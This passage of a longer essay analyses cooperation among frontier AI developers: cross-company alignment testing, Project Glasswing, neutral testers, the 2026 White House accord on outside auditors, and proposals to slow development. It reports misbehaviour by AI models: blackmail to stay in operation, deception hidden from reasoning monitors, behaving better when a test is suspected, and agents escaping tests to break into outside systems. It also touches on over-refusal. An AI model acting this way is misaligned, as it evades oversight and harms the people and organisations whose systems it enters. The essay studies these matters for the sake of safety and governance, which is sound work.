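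Anthropic relied more on automation. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unsigned summary of its report, agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent ran 50 longer investigations of each model, of about 100 turns each. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive in a scenario. The most cautious model was o3, which wrongly refused in about 4 per cent of extreme cases, compared with under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

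The rankings are unreliable because each company designed its tests around its own models. OpenAI's testers wrote one set of hostile conversations by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, then replayed them to Claude. Claude resisted them better than o3 did, but they were not aimed at Claude's weaknesses. Anthropic used Claude to score many of the answers, and its set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's finding in favour of o3 is more convincing because o3 did well despite this possible disadvantage, and because Anthropic had no obvious commercial interest in publishing it.

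OpenAI also passed up a chance to make its competitor look bad. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Claude Opus 4 advised using the same lawful criteria for every applicant, but the automatic grader marked this as a failure because it was not a plain refusal. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the transcripts and concluded that grading errors like this explained most of why Claude appeared to do worse.

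### What a tester can learn from queries

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of access "black-box". The tester sees the model's output, sometimes including its reasoning, but not its internal workings.

Testing a rival's model can reveal a good deal. OpenAI found that o3 usually stated its plans to lie in its reasoning, while Opus 4's reasoning often avoided the language of deception even when the model was deceiving. This matters to anyone who monitors Opus 4 by reading its reasoning. Both models also sometimes wrote that they suspected a test, which may have led them to behave better than they otherwise would.

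Testers can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model schemes in 1 per cent of the runs of a scenario, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If it schemes in 0.1 per cent of runs, the chance is under 10 per cent. More runs would solve that problem, but they would do little to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a particular trigger, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

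A tester with only the public version may also be unable to tell whether a model that won't explain how to make a pathogen lacks the knowledge or has learned not to share it. The owner can settle this by supplying a version without the refusal training, or by letting the tester train the model further. Charnock and colleagues class both further training and seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible next words as "grey-box" access. Researchers with "white-box" access can examine and change the calculations inside the model, and they have found dangerous capabilities this way that questions alone had missed.

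Deeper access also exposes more of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues point out that people can work out some details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone. Details of the training data would help a tester predict which dangerous subjects the model can answer questions about, but would also show a competitor how the company selects and cleans its data.

Even with the same access, an outsider may misjudge a model by setting it up badly. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message" for standing instructions, but Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left developer messages out of the main comparison. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding a developer message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. A tester at another company might not have known to add one.

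### Why the companies tested only released models

A potential shortcoming, according to Felstead, is that the companies tested only models already on sale. The tests took place in June and July, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results came out. Anthropic had therefore tested models that OpenAI was about to replace. When those models were criticized for flattering users and helping with misuse, OpenAI could point to improvements in GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested in the exercise.

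Giving Anthropic access to GPT-5 in July would have made the tests far more useful. But Anthropic would also have learned how good OpenAI's next product was and that its launch was near, and OpenAI had commercial and antitrust reasons not to reveal either.

The companies also had little reason to trust each other with unreleased models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* recounts an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access over the alleged violation. A safety tester and a product engineer may send the same requests, so a model's owner can't easily tell why a competitor is using it.

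Other studies have extended this kind of testing without an exchange between two companies. Anthropic reports that participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. Researchers can do much of this testing through public APIs without a competitor's help, but they normally have to work around the competitor's filters and wait until it releases the model.

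### Project Glasswing

In 2026, Anthropic let competitors use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to repair their own software rather than to evaluate the model. It had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

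Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but they also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, which gives them an interest in its success.

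Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to it and $125 per million it wrote. They were to use the model for defensive work and share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", which leaves a company free to share very little. Anthropic's own commitment was firmer. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any repairs it could disclose.

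Both sides had to reveal something sensitive. Anthropic's partners learned how well its new model worked before it was on general sale. Google and Microsoft had to run their own software through a competitor's model and risk exposing unrepaired flaws.

Publishing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published a hash of the details instead. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can hash them and check the result against the published hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the details when it published the hash, but outsiders can't tell whether the flaw was real or serious until the details are revealed.

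### How many flaws the project fixed

Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, for instance, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, which also tested the model, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The update gave no overall figure for how many of the flaws found by partners had been fixed.

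Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and gave much fuller figures for these.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
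| Repaired | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Finding flaws had become much easier than repairing them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated that maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6 per cent. It also calculated that less than 1 per cent of all discovered flaws had been repaired, but that figure is misleading because it compares open-source repairs with the 10,000 flaws that partners had found, largely in their own products.

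In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that it was too early to expect many repairs, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation was weaker by the time VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, examined five months of Anthropic's records. Anthropic claimed 421 repairs, but its public lists did not add up to that number or agree with each other. One had 82 entries from the standard catalogue of known flaws, and another had 70. VulnCheck suspected careless record-keeping but still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

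### Singh's antitrust objection

Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Some forty powerful companies were exchanging technical information in private, which might lead them to align their behaviour in the market. They also had a tool, Mythos, that their competitors could not get. Google could use it to secure its browser while smaller competitors waited, and CrowdStrike had an advantage over smaller security firms. Once similar models were on general sale, attackers could use them against the excluded companies. Singh warned that a court might treat the exclusion as a collective refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se.

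The second objection depends on who decided to exclude the others. Section 1 requires an agreement, and a supplier acting alone is generally free to choose its customers. Anthropic owned the model, and Singh offers no evidence that Google or CrowdStrike helped decide who else received it. If they did, her case would be much stronger. The partners' promise to share information looks more like an agreement between competitors, but sharing advice on repairing software raises much less antitrust concern than sharing prices.

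The best defence of restricted access is that it limited misuse. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from using such a model to cause severe harm. A general release would have helped a small browser maker find flaws in its software, but criminals could have used the model to find them too.

Singh accepts that advanced AI poses real security risks, but she notes that OpenAI once called GPT-2 potentially too dangerous to release, and the large-scale harms it feared did not follow. The evidence of danger is better for Mythos, because people had confirmed that more than 1,500 of the flaws it found were real, whereas the danger from GPT-2 was a prediction.

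That justifies keeping the model from criminals, but not from a small competitor that can show it is trustworthy. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, and in October the company opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. Singh's criticism is therefore strongest for the first two months, when it was unclear how Anthropic had chosen the participants.

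The partners' head start may also have been short. Axios's *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported in June that an updated OpenAI model had scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8 per cent.

Singh suggests that Anthropic could have asked the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a planned collaboration. The department could have examined how long the exclusivity should last and how to stop partners from using the model to improve their commercial products. It issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

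### Testing by a neutral body

A neutral tester can examine every company's model without letting the companies examine one another's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this with simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulations. This result is more informative than a company's own claim because the institute had given other models the same task.

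But a neutral tester doesn't necessarily publish everything needed to compare companies. In August 2026 the institute told OpenAI that models from two companies had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test. It had identified 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this and said the other 17 involved models from another company, which it did not name. Those numbers make OpenAI look better, but readers can't compare the companies without knowing how many models each had in the test and how often they ran.

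*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the British institute and its American counterpart as examples of testers that get deeper access than ordinary queries allow. A reviewer can also check whether a company is withholding too much. In 2025 Anthropic showed METR the passages it had removed from a pilot risk report and asked whether the removals were appropriate.

Neutral testers still depend heavily on the companies. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on a tester's questions, and a model trained on them may do well without being any safer. A tester who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, though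 confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts reduce that risk.

| | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Project Glasswing | Neutral tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the owner provides** | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | At first, an unreleased model for defensive work | Released or unreleased models, sometimes with deeper access |
| **What competitors learn** | How the other's current models misbehave | How well the model finds flaws | What the tester or the owner discloses |
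| **What the public learns** | Both companies' findings | Totals, and details of some repaired flaws | Selected results |

Testing by a neutral body reveals the least to competitors, but it can miss tests that a competitor would think of. Anthropic said after the 2025 exercise that no single team could think of every useful test. OpenAI found Anthropic's scenarios about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour valuable because they went beyond its own priorities. Companies could still benefit from each other's ideas by giving their tests to a neutral body, which would run them on competitors' unreleased models and send the detailed results only to each model's owner.

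## The White House accord of September 2026: common duties and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised to hire outsiders to check whether their AI safety controls work. They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which they signed with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

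The accord came soon after a series of embarrassing accidents at the companies. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026) connects part of the accord's wording to these incidents in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

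### Four commitments on one page

The text takes up one page and the signatures another. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes from the text.
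2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share best practices, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

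Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies already did some of what the accord covers or had promised to. But three of the accord's four layers exist to check the first, whereas nobody had the job of checking the White House commitments of 2023.

In other ways the accord is weaker than earlier commitments. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The accord has no thresholds, and a company that finds a problem must fix it but may keep selling the model in the meantime. The accord also doesn't require the companies to share test results or release plans with each other. Each auditor reports to its client's board, which probably made the accord much easier for rivals to sign.

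The board committee may prove the most useful layer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that reports only to executives can do little if they ignore it. INPO had the same difficulty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and its president eventually bypassed the executives and went to the board. How well this works in AI depends on the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

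Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both joined the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. It is unclear whether they declined or the White House never asked them. The accord does include xAI, which belongs to neither the Forum nor Thorn's child safety coalition.

### What "morally binding" means in practice

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. The accord creates no new legal duties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, it would owe no fine under the accord, and the other five could do little except complain.

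A company that breaks its promises could still face legal action under other laws. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Trump told reporters that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, but Duball notes that he didn't mention the FTC. Private lawsuits may worry the companies more. OpenAI already faces a class action over the July incident in which its agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic has warned prospective investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

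The accord also mentions that its steps may be worth turning into law over time, but this is a rather weak threat. A few hours before the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. He continues to oppose federal AI legislation, and Congress is deadlocked on it anyway. Most of the legal pressure comes from other governments, such as California and the European Union, whose laws already cover several of the signatories. The accord might provide the impartial check that King, who studied Responsible Care, thought self-regulation needs.

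Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The companies now deal with a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It can summon executives to meetings and embarrass a company that falls behind, but the accord doesn't empower it to punish the company.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company agreed to do.

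| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

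The companies could meet all five deadlines without completing an audit, because the timetable has no date for finishing one. The promise about the board meeting is also weaker than the others, because the White House said only that each company "will aim to" hold it (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

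The order of the dates is odd, because each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to use. The company may well ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so at its first meeting it can confirm that the company has hired people and written documents, but probably not that the controls work.

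It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum for each. If each company sets its own, readers will not be able to compare the audits.

### How an auditor can vouch for a secret

An auditor can read confidential records and publish only a conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. How much the public can rely on that conclusion depends on what the auditor examined, whether it could see the evidence it needed, what rule it applied, and how much of the result it published.

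Suppose a developer runs 2,000 safety tests in three months and has a rule that no model under test may reach the open internet without written approval. (The numbers are invented.) The auditor picks 60 tests at random and reads their logs, looking for connections that nobody approved. If 5 per cent of all the tests broke the rule, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

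So a clean sample is good evidence that violations are rarer than that, but much weaker evidence that they are very rare. If 1 per cent of tests broke the rule, a sample of 60 would include a violation only 45 per cent of the time, and the auditor would have to read about 300 logs to be as confident of finding one as before.

The auditor can publish the rule, the dates, the sample size and the number of violations. Competitors then learn that the developer restricts internet access during tests, which is not a trade secret. The developer can still keep private what the tests measured, how the model scored and when it plans to release the model.

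The calculation works only if the 60 logs are chosen at random, because a developer that chose them itself could pick 60 good ones. The auditor also needs a complete list of the tests, or the developer could leave out those with bad results.

An auditor can learn from logs whether staff followed a rule, but not whether a control would stop a model trying to get around it. To test that, the auditor might plant 100 simulated escape attempts among ordinary activity and count how many the company's monitoring software catches. Publishing the result, say 92 out of 100, would give the public a good indication of how well the software detects such attempts without revealing how it works. Responsible Care's certifiers checked management systems rather than emissions, and AI auditors could make the same mistake by checking only that a monitoring team exists.

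The table shows how an audit could divide the information.

| | What the auditor needs | What the public needs | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | A full list of models, tests and controls | What the audit covered and what it left out | Names and dates of future products |
| **Access** | Original records, staff interviews and a chance to run trials | Whether the company refused any request | The records themselves |
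| **Criteria** | The exact rule and how the company applies it | Enough of the rule to judge how strict it is | Detection methods and settings |
| **Findings** | Every failure it can find | Serious failures and whether the company fixed them | Details that would help an attacker or a rival |

Readers are most likely to misunderstand an audit's scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if an audit leaves out major risks, customers may take a narrow favourable finding as approval of the whole system. For example, an auditor could examine a company's pre-release tests but not the models its own engineers use, which may be newer and less restricted.

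Secrecy and assurance sometimes conflict. Describing a serious flaw before it is repaired may help attackers, but leaving it out may mislead everyone else. A company could delay publication until it has repaired the flaw, as software companies commonly do, but the auditor would have to set the time limit in advance. Otherwise the company could postpone publication indefinitely by delaying the repair.

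Audits also go out of date. A report on a company's controls in January may be of little use by June if the company has since released two new models. For AI agents, the American accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC have started to combine a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests repeated every three months, which Desai considers promising. Something similar for frontier models would cost more, but a yearly audit would miss many of the changes made between audits.

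### When the company writes the test and hires the examiner

Even a competent and honest auditor can produce a misleading result if the company being audited writes the criteria. For example, suppose monitoring software raises 100 alerts at each of two developers, A and B. A requires staff to investigate every alert within 24 hours, while B requires them to investigate "significant" alerts "promptly".

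A's staff investigate 97 alerts in time, and the auditor reports three failures. B's staff investigate 60 and decide that the other 40 were not significant. B's auditor reports no failures because B followed its own rule. A was more careful but has the worse report, so it has a reason to copy B's rule next year.

The remedy is to audit both companies against the same rule. They could share a rule such as a 24-hour limit without revealing how either company detects a problem. The regular meetings promised in the accord would be an obvious place to agree on one. But the companies may find it easiest to choose a rule that all six already meet, which would make the audits comparable but change very little.

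Another problem is that developers pay their auditors. A developer that expects a bad report can look for a lenient auditor, ask for a narrower scope, or hire someone else next year. With only six signatories, a specialist firm that loses one may lose a large share of its income. Auditors therefore have a reason to keep clients happy, and they can do so without lying, by describing a serious failure as an "area for improvement" or accepting the company's explanation too quickly.

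The testing game from the first section shows how much this matters. With a discount factor of 0.8, companies kept testing only if their rivals discovered at least 17 per cent of skipped tests. Suppose an auditor finds 60 per cent of them, but because the client is paying, it describes only half of those plainly in its report. Suppose also that only half of the reports ever become public. The chance that rivals discover a skipped test is then

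0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15,

which is too low. The agreement breaks down even though the auditor finds most of the violations. If the auditor reported everything it found, the figure would be 0.30, and a company would lose by skipping tests.

Publishing the auditor's reports matters just as much, but the accord's four commitments don't require it. The reports go to the board committee, which may be enough to make a conscientious board act but gives the other signatories no evidence that a rival is keeping its word.

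Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. After the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts had concealed huge debts, Congress changed the rules in 2002. At companies listed on the stock market, an independent committee of the board now hires the auditor, and the auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting. Congress also created a body to inspect the auditors. The client still pays, so the conflict remains, but managers can no longer dismiss an auditor merely for being difficult. The accord's board committees could easily hire the AI auditors too, but their stated task is only to receive reports and see that the company responds.

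The six companies could go further by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. INPO works somewhat like this, since no single nuclear plant can choose or dismiss its inspectors.

### Rules for auditors, as proposed by auditors

The accord calls for independent auditors without defining independence or saying who is qualified. Desai calls this a critical gap and wants the companies to agree on minimum qualifications. Auditors would have to disclose their business relationships with a developer before they start, explain their methods, and let another organisation review the quality of their work. A firm that had helped design a company's controls would face hard questions about its independence if it then audited them. Desai also favours accreditation, in which a recognised body checks an auditor's competence and impartiality, "where appropriate".

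*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that without rules, auditors who do the work properly can lose business on price to those who don't.

Both commentaries come from people who sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI audits and would presumably gain customers if companies had to use an accredited firm. A strict accreditation requirement might exclude non-profit groups such as METR, which know far more about dangerous models than most audit firms but may not have the required accreditation.

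Still, I think the argument about price is right. A company that only wants a certificate has an incentive to buy the cheapest one, and a customer who sees two certificates can't easily tell which auditor spent three months on the work and which spent a week. The rules would have to let in different kinds of expert, as Desai accepts. She says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background, in her view, qualifies someone to assess everything. A joint team would probably do better than either alone.

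Accreditation can establish that an auditor is competent and has no financial stake in the result, but it can't settle how good a frontier developer's controls ought to be. Accountants have had decades to agree on what proper accounts look like, while AI developers have no agreed standard for their controls. Even an excellent auditor may therefore have to apply a standard that later turns out to be too low.

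### The defence of self-regulation

The accord's supporters argue that the companies are best placed to control their own models. Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has also spoken in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

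They also point out that a company can rewrite an internal control in a week, while Congress may need years to amend a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force on AI obsolete. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies need to make models safer as well as more capable.

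The speed argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weak reason to make the audit voluntary. Congress could require an independent audit and let a standards body update the criteria every few months. The complexity of the models supports having experts do the audit, but those experts don't have to work for the companies.

Some supporters make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both described the accord as a start. Even if nobody can compare the six companies' audits, having them would be better than having none, provided that customers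 and legislators don't mistake them for proof of safety.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, considers the whole approach inadequate. He wants strong legal liability, regulation, and a change in the competition that drives developers to take risks that the public bears. Amodei and others have also called for slower development, which the accord doesn't require. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, is sceptical of relying so much on self-policing, since the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

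Liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent harm, but it could also make audits less frank. If an audit report describes a dangerous flaw and the company is slow to fix it, an injured person's lawyer will want to show that report to a court. This gives the company a reason to ask for vague wording or to keep its most dangerous systems out of the audit. A safe harbour could reduce this problem, but it would have to protect only companies that commission a full audit and promptly fix what it finds.

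### Do the rules favour the largest companies?

Chen (2026) argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that the largest developers have presented themselves as the natural choice to write AI safety rules and can absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller competitors. A group of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to pass safety and transparency rules that don't protect the leading companies from competition.

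This objection is weak for now, because the accord is voluntary and a start-up that hasn't signed has no obligations under it. It would matter much more if Congress turned the accord into law, or if banks and hospitals began to refuse software from developers that hadn't been audited. Suppose an audit costs $4 million. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one with $40 million. If the six signatories had also written the criteria, they might have chosen ones that suit large companies, such as a separate internal team for every kind of risk.

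The companies' regular meetings could then also create an antitrust problem, because a common standard can restrain competition if it shuts out rivals without a good safety reason. Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from the Sherman Act. They could lower the risk by publishing the standards and letting smaller developers, customers and outside researchers help write them.

Desai also wants audits that smaller developers can afford, with requirements that match the risk. California's SB 53 addresses this by reserving its main duties for developers with large revenues. Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, because a small company can build a powerful model cheaply by distilling a larger rival's. A rule that exempts every small company would therefore miss some of the models that most need an audit.

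## Agreeing to slow down: the 2026 pacing proposals and the antitrust dispute

The White House accord does not limit how fast its six signatories develop AI. Seventeen days before they signed it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A joint slowdown is a bigger commitment for competitors than an outside audit, because every member gives up sales and needs proof that the others are doing the same. It may also violate antitrust law, and companies, lawyers and legislators disagree about whether to change that law.

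### From a conditional pause to slower progress

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead observes that none could be confident that the others would follow.

In mid-2026, Anthropic wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement, which means AI designing and building its own successor, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. It argued that stopping alone would only change which company was in front.

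In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' systems. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn how such failures happen from today's models, whereas the models of 2023 were too weak for that.

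His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

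OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Two days after the essay appeared, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call as gaining traction among the heads of the largest companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also held talks about slowing down.

Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that when Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves the current rankings. That doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason not to let that company set the terms of the slowdown.

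In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He sounded less willing to stop or pause than Anthropic had in its offer earlier in the year, although he added that the company would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He now wanted Congress to pass a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

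Foreign competition limits how much time a slowdown could gain. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but that the lead had shrunk to between 4 and 6 months. If American developers stopped for a year while everyone else continued, they would lose the lead without gaining the year or two that Amodei wants. He therefore proposes slowing progress rather than stopping it, along with export controls to hold China back. The weakest point in his plan is that the controls may not hold China back enough.

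OpenAI had meanwhile stopped some of its own work twice. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Neither pause depended on what a rival did, and Anthropic's argument against stopping alone doesn't really apply here, because OpenAI was fixing its own controls and benefited whether or not anyone else stopped. But an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a year of slower progress, so the pauses are poor evidence that OpenAI would accept a year-long slowdown.

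### A limit based on prediction

An agreement to slow AI development needs a way to measure how fast it is progressing. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using how well a model predicts text it has never seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Developers first train a model to guess the next token in a huge collection of text and code. This stage is called pretraining, and the measure of its success is the loss:

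loss = the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.6, the loss would be 0.51. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well by then. He therefore wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

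OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models along with the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A developer would take about 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but under seven weeks at the new rate, which leaves little time to negotiate what should happen next.

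Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss alone would be a bad limit.

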